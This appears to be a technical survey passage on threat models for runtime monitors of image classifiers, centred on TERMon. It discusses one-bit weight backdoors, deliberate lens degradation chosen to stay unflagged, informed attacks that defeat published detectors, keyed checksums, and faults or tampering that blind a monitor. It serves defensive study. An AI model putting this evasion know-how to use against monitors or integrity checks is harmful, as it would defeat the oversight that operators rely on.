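A camera that classifies ten images a second would take about five hours to collect enough images to reveal the backdoor through the flag rate. Nothing else could shift the flag rate during that time, and severe fog raised it to 15.3%. In practice, a behavioural check calibrated on clean inputs can't detect a backdoor with so small an effect on the flag rate before someone uses it.

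The backdoors in the 2026 studies are less stealthy. In Wang, Roy and Fei's six tests, they reduced clean accuracy by 0.5 to 11 percentage points. A monitor might detect the larger losses, but TERMon's tests include none of this size, and a network's features often look normal even when its answer is wrong. TERMon's test network misclassifies 16% of clean images, but TERMon flags only 1% of clean images.

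The trigger itself may be easier to detect. In the one-bit attack, the trigger drives up one activation in the layer before the output. In TERMon's test network, that layer is the first fully connected one, and its largest activation is among the eight monitored features. If the trigger pushes this value beyond the range for the attacker's class, TERMon will flag the inference. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker could accept a weaker trigger that stays within the range. TERMon would also flag the inference only after the model has given the wrong answer, and it raises an alarm only after two flags in three inferences.

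An integrity check can detect the attack before the trigger appears. Wang, Roy and Fei hashed the weights just before the first inference and detected the attack because the hash didn't match one made in advance. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for 262 KiB of weights and 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB.

The check must read the copy of the weights that the device is using, because the flips exist only in working memory. The file on disk is unchanged, so an auditor who reloads the model before inspecting it overwrites the flipped bits. The prototype also ran its check only once, when the model was deployed. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between periodic checks. If a device processes ten images a second and checks its weights every ten minutes, a bit flipped just after one check can affect almost 6,000 inferences before the next.

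### Rewriting the entry for backdoors

A backdoored model is corrupted, but the harm appears on crafted inputs rather than ordinary ones. Testing corrupted models only on ordinary inputs, and crafted inputs only on undamaged models, therefore misses this combination of threats.

The threat model needs a separate entry for an attacker who can both change a weight and later influence an input. *What Are the Prerequisites?*, a page on the one-bit attack's project site, lists both abilities as prerequisites, along with white-box knowledge and vulnerable memory. Influencing an input is often easy, because anyone can hold a printed pattern in front of a camera. But the attacks above put their triggers directly into the digital image, so their success rates may not hold for printed patterns.

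The entry should state how often the monitor flags the corrupted model on ordinary images and, separately, how often it does so on images that contain the trigger. Unchanged accuracy does not prove that a bit flip is harmless, so if an attacker could have caused the flip, the safe response is to reload the weights even when the model seems to work normally.

### Damage that looks like weather or wear

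An attacker can smear grease on a lens, stick a frosted film over it, or fill the scene with smoke. The images then look like those from a worn camera or a foggy day. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or access to the device's memory.

Sateesan and Dushku classify fog and sensor degradation as shift. Their crafted-input attacker may "modify inference inputs", which taken literally includes smearing grease on the lens. But they tested crafted inputs only with changes of at most eight levels per colour value, and a smear changes many pixels by far more. Deliberate degradation is therefore within their stated scope as a crafted input, but the only relevant measurements are the ones for shift.

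Those measurements don't carry over directly to sabotage, because a saboteur can choose when and how to corrupt the image. TERMon flagged 76.2% of images with severely reduced contrast but fewer than 2.3% of those with any one of ten other corruptions, including blur. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, it flagged at most 8.6%. That average might describe a camera exposed to each corruption equally often, but a saboteur would choose something like blur, if blur makes the model fail.

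For accidental shift, the expected number of unflagged errors is a sum over conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs. For a saboteur, the relevant figure is the worst case among the set *K* of conditions they can produce:

$$\max_{k \in K}\; e_k\,(1-d_k)$$

Suppose that the model is wrong on 60% of low-contrast images and 40% of blurred ones (both rates are hypothetical). If the monitor flags 76% of the low-contrast errors and 2% of the blur errors, about 14% of the low-contrast images produce unflagged errors, compared with 39% of the blurred ones. Blur is therefore much more useful to the attacker, even though it causes fewer errors.

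The saboteur also chooses how long the attack lasts. At ten images a second, three seconds of smoke give TERMon only 30 inferences. If each has an independent 2.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of two flags within any three inferences in a row is about 3%. A more patient attacker could instead make the view slightly worse each week, so that the operator blames an ageing lens.

A dirty lens needs the same repair whether the cause is wear or an attack, but the follow-up differs. If an operator records an attack as "wear", they will clean the lens and close the case, and the attacker can come back. The images alone may not show the cause. Fog is unlikely if a second camera has a clear view, and a lens that clouds over shortly before a break-in is worth investigating.

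The threat model should include a natural and a deliberate version of each shift condition. For the natural version, it should record how often the condition occurs and how long it lasts. For the deliberate version, it should record the access an attacker needs, the worst degradation they can cause, and the shortest period in which a wrong answer would help them. Some deliberate versions will be too difficult to be worth attempting. Faking heavy snow across a motorway is hard, for example, but anyone within reach of a camera can smear its lens.

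### An accident that hits the attacker's bit

A random hardware fault can flip the same bit that an attacker would have chosen. The stored weights are then identical in both cases, so no check on the weights or the model's behaviour at that moment can distinguish the fault from the attack.

A random fault is far less likely to flip a particular bit than an attacker who can target specific bits. TERMon's FP32 test network has about 19 million weight bits, so one random flip has about a one in 19 million chance of hitting a particular bit. For accidents, it is reasonable to average over all bits, as Sateesan and Dushku do with their random flips, but that average is irrelevant to a targeted attack.

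A backdoor created by a random bit flip is also less likely to do harm than one created by an attacker who intends to use it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found 789 weights suitable for a one-bit backdoor. The network has roughly 11 million weights of 32 bits each. If each suitable weight has one bit that would create the backdoor when flipped, a random flip has about a one in 450,000 chance of creating the same weakness. But nobody would know about the accidental backdoor or have designed a trigger for it, so it would probably never do harm.

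The location of the flip is weak evidence about its cause. A failed memory test shows that the cell is faulty, but it doesn't rule out an attack, because Rowhammer also relies on weak cells. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), a study of a similar one-bit attack, found 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, and the retested cells stayed vulnerable after a reboot. Matching flips on different devices are stronger evidence. If two cameras of the same model have the same single weight bit flipped, an accident is very unlikely, unless both loaded the same damaged file.

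The threat model can keep one entry for changed weights, since accidents and attacks have the same effect on the model, but it needs a separate likelihood estimate for each. Failure rates give the estimate for accidents, while the estimate for attacks depends on who can reach the memory and how precisely they can flip bits. Until there is evidence about the cause, the response should be safe in either case.

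### Sorting by cause and sorting by effect

*AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard chain from safety engineering. A fault is a potential cause, such as a damaged memory cell. An error is a wrong internal state, such as an activation that is far too large. A failure is a wrong result that reaches the user. Classifying by cause means identifying who or what produced the fault, while classifying by effect starts from the error or failure, which is all a behavioural monitor can measure.

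TERMon's "corrupted weights" category describes where the damage is, while its "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" categories describe intent. Mixing the two doesn't affect TERMon's flags, because it doesn't try to identify causes, but it leaves the operator with several possible responses.

Esposito and colleagues argue that a monitor should identify the cause of a problem, because a hardware fault calls for self-tests and maintenance, while an altered input calls for rejecting the input or acting more cautiously. They tried this on a ResNet-50 in a split-computing system, where the edge device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. The device sends the server a compressed set of activations, called a feature map, and a small neural network on the server labels each one as clean, faulty or adversarial.

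With feature maps compressed to three channels, the detector had a reported F1 score of 97.84%. F1 combines precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) with recall (the share of a class that gets the right label). The detector increased the number of operations by 31.07%. Each row below shows how the detector labelled one kind of feature map.

| True condition | Labelled clean | Labelled faulty | Labelled adversarial |
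|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.58% | 0% | 4.42% |
| Faulty | 1.27% | 96.69% | 2.04% |
| Adversarial | 2.01% | 0.03% | 97.96% |

These figures imply an average F1 of about 96.8% if the classes are equally common, slightly below the reported score. That is still a good result on such a test, but it doesn't mean that an "adversarial" label is usually right in use. The test had roughly equal numbers of each class. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the rest are clean. The share of "adversarial" labels that are correct is then

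$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9796}{0.0001 \times 0.9796 + 0.9999 \times 0.0442} \approx 0.2\%$$

At ten images a second, the detector would report about 38,000 attacks a day on clean inputs.

The score also depends on several assumptions about the threats. The attacker knows the layers on the device but can only query those on the server, and may alter the input but not the weights. The connection between device and server is intact. The faults are simulated errors in the device's calculations, not flipped bits in stored weights, and the researchers removed samples that contained NaN. These faults were easy to recognise, since the standard deviation of the feature maps was 0.11 for faulty samples, compared with 0.70 for clean ones and 0.74 for adversarial ones. Other faults may be harder to recognise.

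The detector learned from examples of both kinds of corruption, and it assigns every input to one of three classes, even fog, which has no class of its own. A triggered backdoor involves both a changed weight and a crafted input, so neither corruption label would be fully right. If an attacker injects a fault that resembles the simulated ones, the correct output for this detector is "faulty", and the operator may order maintenance when there is an intruder. The detector distinguishes how the feature map went wrong, which indicates intent only if attackers never cause faults.

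A threat model can therefore list effects first, since those are what the monitor measures, and then give every plausible cause of each effect:

| Effect | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weight, normal behaviour | Harmless fault, dormant backdoor | Reload the weights and look for the same flip on other devices |
| Changed weight, abnormal behaviour | Damaging fault, attack on accuracy | Stop relying on the output, reload, and watch for a repeat |
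| Lasting change in the images | Weather, wear, sabotage | Inspect the sensor and compare it with another one |
| One abnormal inference | Rare scene, crafted input, backdoor trigger | Save the image and check the weights in memory |

### How the road-vehicle standards divide the same hazards

Carmakers sort these hazards by cause, using three standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), calls these shortcomings "functional insufficiencies" and also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks at every stage of the vehicle's life, from concept to decommissioning.

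| Standard | Corrupted weight | Poor camera image |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Random memory fault | Broken camera |
| ISO 21448 | Not its subject | Fog that the model can't handle |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Bit flipped by an attacker | Image altered by an attacker |

Dividing by cause makes sense because each cause needs different evidence. Texas Instruments (2021) lists the ISO 26262 targets for random hardware failures. At the strictest safety level, ASIL D, the limit is ten failures per billion hours, so a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year could have about three such failures a year. No such rate exists for an attacker, who might do nothing for years and then attack every car in a week. For attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 instead rates feasibility and potential harm. According to LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools, that standard takes its ratings for safety harm from ISO 26262, so the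 safety consequences of accidental and deliberate bit flips can be rated on the same scale.

A stray electromagnetic pulse and a deliberate one can flip the same bits, but they fall under different standards and may be handled by different teams. ISO 21448 (2022) excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and cybersecurity threats. A table from an automotive safety workshop (IEEE, 2022) assigns weather and electromagnetic interference from the surroundings to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several more specialised standards, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

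Spraying paint on a car's camera is even harder to place. The paint exploits no flaw in the software, so a security team might reasonably leave it to the safety team. The safety team could treat it as foreseeable misuse by another road user, which ISO 21448 covers, or as an attack, which the standard excludes. A carmaker can settle this by assigning each effect in the monitor's threat model to one team, which must respond without waiting to learn the cause.

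## Deciding what the attacker knows about the monitor

Whether the attacker knows the model and whether the attacker knows the monitor are separate choices in a threat model. A thief may have copied a camera's weights without noticing that the camera has a monitor, and someone who has read the TERMon paper knows how TERMon works without having any camera's weights. TERMon flagged 16.1% of the PGD images that fooled its test network, but that attack took no account of TERMon.

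"White-box" often means only that the attacker knows the model, so a detection rate "under white-box attack" can come from a test where the attacker tried to evade the detector or one where the attacker didn't know it existed.

### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defined three levels for an attacker who crafts inputs.

| Level | Knows the detector's design and training method | Has the trained detector's parameters |
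|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | No | No |
| Limited knowledge | Yes | No |
| Perfect knowledge | Yes | Yes |

The attacker normally has the classifier at all three levels. The exception is a limited-knowledge attacker facing a single network that both classifies and detects, because an attacker who had the classifier would also have the detector. A monitor-aware attacker may have limited or perfect knowledge, so a threat model that uses the term "monitor-aware" should specify which.

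A detector that can't catch attackers who don't know it exists will not catch better-informed ones. A limited-knowledge test, in which the attacker knows how the detector works but not its parameters, is worth running only if the detector catches unaware attackers and fails against fully informed ones. The test then shows how much protection comes from hiding the parameters.

Other researchers use the same terms differently. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) calls an attacker "Limited Knowledge" if they have the full classifier but don't know that a detector exists. Carlini and Wagner would call this zero knowledge.

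### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Fully informed attackers defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even against attackers who knew nothing about the detectors, six did much worse than their designers had reported, because the original tests had used weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector that examined the network's inner layers had caught 99% of weak attacks. When an attacker who still knew nothing about it used a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

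To measure how much a detector hindered the attacker, Carlini and Wagner compared how far an image had to move from the original:

$$d(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}$$

The inner-layer detector raised the average distance an informed attacker needed from 0.169 to 0.227, and people could not see the change to the image at either distance. For comparison, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels, the limit in TERMon's tests, gives a distance of 1.74.

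The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images for which the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distance between the original and altered images about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change was still imperceptible. Attacks designed with knowledge of the detector succeeded 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on that detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a much better result for the detector. Instead, they worked out why the attack had failed, changed it and got the 98%. A team testing its own detector has less reason to keep going after its first attack fails.

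Another detector happened to work on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks made them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector found no difference between normal and altered images on that dataset.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applies this rule to crafted inputs, treating the classifier and the defence as public and only a key as secret. The rule makes practical sense because a monitor's design can leak through papers, patents, former staff and every device sold, and replacing a leaked design may take years, whereas replacing a key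 can take seconds. The argument is especially strong for edge devices, because the attacker can buy one.

As with knowledge of the model, assuming that the attacker knows about the monitor also covers attackers who don't. This holds for the best possible informed attack, but not necessarily for the one a team tried. If a detector catches a larger share of informed attacks than uninformed ones, the informed attack was probably weak, and the lower detection rate is the safer one to quote.

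Testing against attackers who do not know about the monitor can still be worthwhile, because many real attackers use simple tactics and will never study a monitor, and the test takes little effort. But the result may stop applying while the product is still in use. A camera can stay on a wall for ten years, and attackers might learn about its monitor within the first year.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to keep a secret if the secret is a replaceable key. Taran and colleagues report that their keyed defence works against well-known attacks in black-box and gray-box settings. Those results don't cover an attacker who has extracted the key.

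A defender could also keep each camera's thresholds secret. If every camera sets its own, learning one camera's exact thresholds doesn't reveal another's. However, all the cameras have to keep their false-positive rates near the same target, so their thresholds can't differ much, and knowing the typical values may be almost as useful to an attacker as knowing the exact ones. TERMon's thresholds follow from the model and its training images, so anyone with a copy of the model and similar images could estimate them.

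The 2017 tests also suggest that hiding a detector's parameters adds little protection, since secrecy helps only if attacks fail without the hidden information. For one detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to train a substitute. Attacks planned on the substitute succeeded 98% of the time against the real detector, the same rate as with no detector, and needed only 4% more distance from the original input.

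### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an altered image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Call a detector robust for an image *x* at budget *ε* if it accepts *x* with the right label and, for every altered version within distance *ε*, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything:

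1. Run the detector on the incoming image *x̂*. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose that the attacker moved the image by at most *ε*/2. The search can't come back empty, because the original *x* is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other image *x′* first, but then

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

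so the detector's guarantee covers *x′* too, and the label is right. A detector that is robust to changes of eight levels therefore yields a classifier that is robust to changes of four. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

This gives readers a way to check published claims. From a detector's reported figures, its accuracy under attack, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence, is at least

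$$1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{error rate on clean images}$$

and a classifier facing half the budget should be able to match it. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best in existence. One claimed the equivalent of 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget where the best classifier managed 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors completely.

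For TERMon on PGD images, the formula gives 1 − 0.01 − 0.84 − 0.16, or about −0.01. A negative bound is uninformative, so the formula gives no reason to doubt TERMon's modest claim.

The search in step 2 is infeasible for a real network, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient robust detector, even if no efficient robust classifier exists. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. This gives reason to doubt that such a detector exists, but it does not prove that none does.

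The theorem also requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The area of a sticker doesn't qualify, so the result doesn't directly apply to printed patches. The theorem's standard of robustness also includes every altered image that would get past the detector, whether or not an attacker could find it. A detector with a secret key might fail by this standard and still stop attackers who lack the key.

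Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, account for both computing power and secrets. Their attacker sees the model and the detection rule but not a private string that the defender keeps, which formalises Kerckhoffs's principle. They prove that every learnable classification task has an attack that beats all defenders with up to roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands all attackers with up to roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. They also show that tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, can have neither when the gap in resources is somewhat smaller.

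The guarantee is too weak to determine whether a given camera can have a good detector. For one choice of parameters, the guaranteed defence may answer up to 54% of the attacker's inputs wrongly, or else flag them at a rate only 0.1 percentage points away from normal.

### Two recent input detectors under informed attack

Yun and colleagues designed a detector that measures inconsistency between a network's layers. Small extra networks, trained only on normal images, reconstruct the middle layers' activations from the last layer's, and a large error suggests an altered image. A second test measures how much the network's output changes when the image is slightly transformed. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, the two tests together reached an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.9985 for FGSM and 0.9999 for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

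The tests below count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. The attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer without being flagged, and robust accuracy is the share of these images on which it fails. All the tests use changes of at most eight levels and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeated queries to the classifier, ignoring the detector | 97.6% |
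| Informed attack, existing method | 33.7% |
| Informed attack aimed at the detector's combined score | 20.7–23.4% |

Without a detector, the query attack left robust accuracy at 5.5%. The detector stopped nearly all attempts, but more than three quarters succeeded once the attack took the detector into account. The choice of informed attack also matters, because a paper that tested only the first of the two would have reported a figure about 50% higher.

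When Yun and colleagues paired the detector with a classifier trained on altered images, robust accuracy rose to at least 93.3%. Such training may make a classifier worse on normal images, and this figure excludes the normal images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier were 85% accurate on normal images, Tramèr's formula would imply a classifier with at least 74% accuracy at four levels, and if it were 95% accurate, at least 84%. The best that Tramèr cites is about 79%, so the claim would be ordinary for the 85% classifier but remarkable for the 95% one.

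*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a detector designed with informed attackers in mind. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on altered images meant to fool both. "Signatures" of normal activations for each class, used only during training, help generate harder examples. In use, the detector flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the class that the classifier chose.

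Each attack on this detector and four older ones was designed for the detector it targeted. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, between 51% and 58% of successful eight-level attacks got past the verifier, compared with 97% to 100% for the older detectors. This is progress, and Tramèr's formula gives no reason to doubt it, because the CIFAR-10 figures imply a classifier with about 30% accuracy at four levels, far below 79%.

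The improvement came from training the verifier on attacks, not from the signatures. On CIFAR-10, removing the signatures slightly reduced the share of attacks that got past the verifier, from 57% to 51%, though it also lowered accuracy on normal images. Removing the training on attacks raised the share to 99.8%. A monitor's designers therefore have to anticipate the informed attacker during training as well as testing.

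Protection against one kind of change did not carry over to another. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried an attack that limited the total distance (to 3.0) instead of the change to each value. It got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The size of the limit may explain much of these results. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an eight-level change can cover a distance of at most 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 is considerably looser. STL-10 images normally measure 96 × 96 pixels, so an eight-level change can cover up to 5.2, and a limit of 3.0 is tighter.

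At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.5% of informed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. TERMon caught 16.1%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the attackers did not know about TERMon. How TERMon would do against an informed attacker is unknown. The verifier also needs more computation, since it runs a second full network for every image while TERMon computes eight numbers.

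### RADAR's keyed checksum

Integrity checks on weights have an advantage over input detectors, because the maker knows in advance what every weight should be. A cryptographic hash detects practically any change, even if the attacker knows the algorithm and the stored reference value, provided that they can't alter that value. The reason to use a weaker check is that it runs faster.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, describe a faster check for 8-bit weights, which runs each time the processor fetches weights from DRAM. It divides a layer's weights into groups and adds up each group to get a sum *M*. From each sum it keeps only two bits:

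$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A sum of 300, for example, gives *S<sub>A</sub>* = 1 and *S<sub>B</sub>* = 0. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the sum by 128, so it might fall to 172, which gives *S<sub>A</sub>* = 0 and *S<sub>B</sub>* = 1. A single such flip always changes *S<sub>B</sub>*, but two in the same group can cancel out and leave the sum unchanged.

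RADAR uses two secrets to make it hard for an attacker to choose weight changes that cancel out in the check. One is a 16-bit key that determines which weights the check adds and which it subtracts. The other is how weights from scattered places in the layer are grouped together. The device keeps the correct signatures in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't change.

RADAR assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters, uses the 2019 bit-flip attack and knows about the checksum, but doesn't know the key or the grouping. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this is limited knowledge. The checksum caught an average of 9.6 out of ten bit flips in a ResNet-18 when the flips were chosen without regard to RADAR. With groups of 512 weights, it added 1.8% to the simulated inference time and needed 5.6 KB of storage. Setting every flagged group to zero raised ImageNet accuracy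 from 0.18% to 60.7%, compared with 69.8% before the attack.

To model the knowledgeable attacker, Li and colleagues added ten more flips to hide the first ten. Detection dropped sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but with scattered groups it stayed close to its level against the ordinary attack. Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping the grouping secret, and we shouldn't expect the same result against an attacker who has learned it.

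A 16-bit key has only 65,536 possible values, far fewer than a 128-bit key, which is common in cryptography. It may be enough here if attackers can't read the stored signatures, because then they couldn't check guesses on their own computers.

An attacker could also avoid flipping the top bits. Li and colleagues found that doing the same damage to a ResNet-20 then took around 30 flips instead of ten, and they proposed a third signature bit to detect such attacks. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that their backdoor attack could avoid the top bits too. They estimate that protecting every bit would raise RADAR's time overhead on a ResNet-20 to about 40%. Neither group tested this backdoor against RADAR. Needing 30 flips would not necessarily stop such an attacker, since planting the backdoor in a ResNet-32 already took 95.

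### Weight reconstruction, with and without warning

Tol and colleagues tested their backdoor against another defence, weight reconstruction, which spreads the effect of a changed weight over other weights so that no single change matters much. They planted the backdoor in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, first as an attacker unaware of the defence and then as one who had planned for it.

| Situation | Triggered images sent to the attacker's class | Accuracy on clean images |
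|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Defence, unaware attacker | 32.89% | 91.02% |
| Defence, informed attacker | 94.04% | 89.51% |

The defence reduced the backdoor's success by almost two thirds against the unaware attacker, while lowering accuracy by less than one point, but did not reduce it at all against the informed attacker. The informed attack lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, which might make the backdoor slightly easier to notice.

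The figures assume that every chosen bit flips. This assumption makes little difference, because the undefended backdoor succeeded 89.58% of the time on real memory. It matters more that weight reconstruction, as Tol and colleagues describe it, has no key, so attackers who know the method can predict what it will do to their changes.

### ObfusBFA's fresh random numbers

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows the original model, its weights and training data, the compiler settings and the defence's algorithm. Only the random numbers that the defence generates on the device and the resulting altered program stay secret. Yan and colleagues compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle.

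ObfusBFA disrupts attacks rather than detecting them. It inserts operations that do nothing, such as layers that pass input through unchanged, neurons with zero weights and empty processor instructions. The model's answers stay the same, but its sensitive bits move to unpredictable places in memory, so flips aimed at the original positions hit more or less random bits. In tests of two attacks on program code, the models kept their original accuracy.

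An attacker who can reconstruct the altered program could find the sensitive bits again, so Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new secret layout about every ten minutes, a step that takes around a second. They say this is frequent enough because Rowhammer attacks take hours. But they also mention attacks that flip the bits in dozens of seconds. If an attacker can read the new layout and flip the bits that quickly, ten minutes is too long.

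The defence also depends on random flips being harmless. Yan and colleagues' results support this for code. Of 154,554 conditional jumps in a library, reversing 85 lowered accuracy, reversing another 148 caused a crash or a timeout, and reversing the rest had no effect. But random flips can ruin FP32 models, and CoarseHammer ruins 8-bit models by hitting almost any bits in their wide parameters. Shifting these flips a short distance may not help if they still land in the same region. A threat model in which only a random layout is secret should therefore also specify how much damage an attacker can do without knowing that layout.

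### Questions to ask of a detection rate

1. Did the attacker know nothing about the monitor, only its design, or its parameters too? If the answer is just "white-box" or "limited knowledge", how does the paper define the term?
2. What was the false-positive rate? Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.
3. What is the rate a share of: all altered inputs, those that fooled the model, or those that the model would otherwise have classified correctly?
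4. How hard did the testers try to defeat their own monitor? Did they improve an informed attack that failed, and can outsiders repeat the test? For seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study, the designers had not released their code.
5. How large were the changes, and did the test include a kind of change that the designers hadn't prepared for?
6. What has to stay secret, and for how long? Can the maker replace it, and would extracting it from one device expose the others?
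7. For an input detector, does the claimed rate imply a better classifier than anyone has built?

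## Listing what the monitor takes on trust

An attacker who can't evade a monitor may be able to break it instead. The monitor consists of stored numbers, circuits and wires, and some faults in these can stop it from flagging anything. Ageing and manufacturing defects can have the same effect without an attacker.

*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) measured what such faults do to hardware malware detectors. Each detector uses a small classifier to decide whether a program is malicious, based on the processor's performance counters, which count low-level events while programs run. The researchers simulated permanent faults in the classifiers' decision points and single bit flips in their stored parameters.

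One classifier, a decision tree that uses four counters, normally catches 97.0% of malware. The worst single fault reduced this to 36.9%. Of the 3,910 faults tried in this tree, only 3.9% lowered detection by five percentage points or more, and 51.5% had almost no effect on the detection or false-positive rate. A linear classifier had only 25 places for a fault, but 28% of those faults lowered detection by at least five points, and one bit flip reduced it to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's parameters.

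These results come from simulations of simplified circuits, and malware detectors differ from neural-network monitors, but TERMon also compares numbers with stored limits. It also helps to know which parts matter most. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate that perfectly protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 points.

### A checklist of trusted parts

A monitor may depend on eight things staying intact. The last column shows where each one is in Sateesan and Dushku's TERMon prototype.

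| Part | What an attacker gains by controlling it | In TERMon's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | Limits wide enough to accept an attack | CIFAR-10 training images, processed before deployment |
| Stored references and thresholds | The same, on a device already in use | 720 bytes next to the decision logic |
| Path that delivers the features | Normal-looking features for an abnormal inference | Software on the main processor |
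| Reported class | A comparison with the wrong class's limits | Software on the main processor |
| Decision logic | No flags | A separate circuit |
| Configuration access | New limits, or a disabled monitor | The same interface that carries the features |
| Alarm line | Alarms that nobody receives | An interrupt to the processor and a pin to an external controller |
| Whatever responds | Alarms that have no effect | Outside the design |

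Calibration data is easy to overlook because it is used only before the device is deployed. Only about three images lie beyond each of TERMon's limits, so someone who could add five extreme images that the model classifies as ships could move a limit for that class almost anywhere. Calibrating on the device carries a different risk, because if the model is already corrupted, the monitor would record its corrupted behavior as normal.

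The reported class determines which limits TERMon applies. If the software reported "frog" to TERMon but "ship" to the device's controls, TERMon would check an answer that the device didn't act on.

A monitor that responds to an alarm by reloading the model has to trust that the backup copy is clean. If it stops the device instead, anyone who can trigger false alarms can stop the device. Frequent false alarms may also lead the operator to switch the monitor off. In the malware study, 44% of the faults in the linear classifier raised its false-positive rate by at least five points without greatly reducing detection.

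TERMon's threat model excludes faults in activations, registers, arithmetic units, control flow and feature extraction. It also excludes attackers who tamper with the features on their way to TERMon, alter or disable the monitor, or stop the model from producing a prediction. Together, these exclusions cover the feature path, the thresholds, the decision logic and configuration access. They omit the calibration images, the reported class and the response, and it is unclear whether "disable" includes cutting the alarm line.

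The threat model excludes the case where a model stops producing predictions. TERMon evaluates an inference only when features arrive, so a frozen camera raises no flags. A timer that raises an alarm when features stop arriving would detect the failure, but Sateesan and Dushku don't describe one.

### How far TERMon's isolation reaches

The prototype runs on a chip that combines an ARM processor with programmable logic, hardware that a designer can configure as a custom circuit. The processor runs the neural network, computes the eight features and sends them with the predicted class to the circuit over an internal connection. The circuit then makes its decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its maximum speed.

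Isolation is one of Sateesan and Dushku's main arguments for monitoring in hardware. A software monitor may respond late when the processor is busy, or fail if someone compromises the software. Their prototype avoids these problems only in the final step, the comparison. A busy processor can still deliver the features late, and compromised software can deliver false ones. The two-cycle figure doesn't include the time needed to compute the features.

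Software may also be able to change the limits. The processor writes them once, during configuration, and Sateesan and Dushku don't state whether the circuit blocks later changes. They list protected thresholds as future work. On this family of chips, the processor also loads the circuit into the programmable logic, so software with enough privilege could replace the whole monitor.

The separate circuit therefore adds little security in the prototype. The same test in software would take at most 16 comparisons per inference, and the processor already does the harder work of computing the features. The circuit's clearest benefit is its pin to an external safety controller, which can receive an alarm even if the processor does not respond. That helps when the alarm-handling software has crashed, but not when an attacker controls the software that computes the features.

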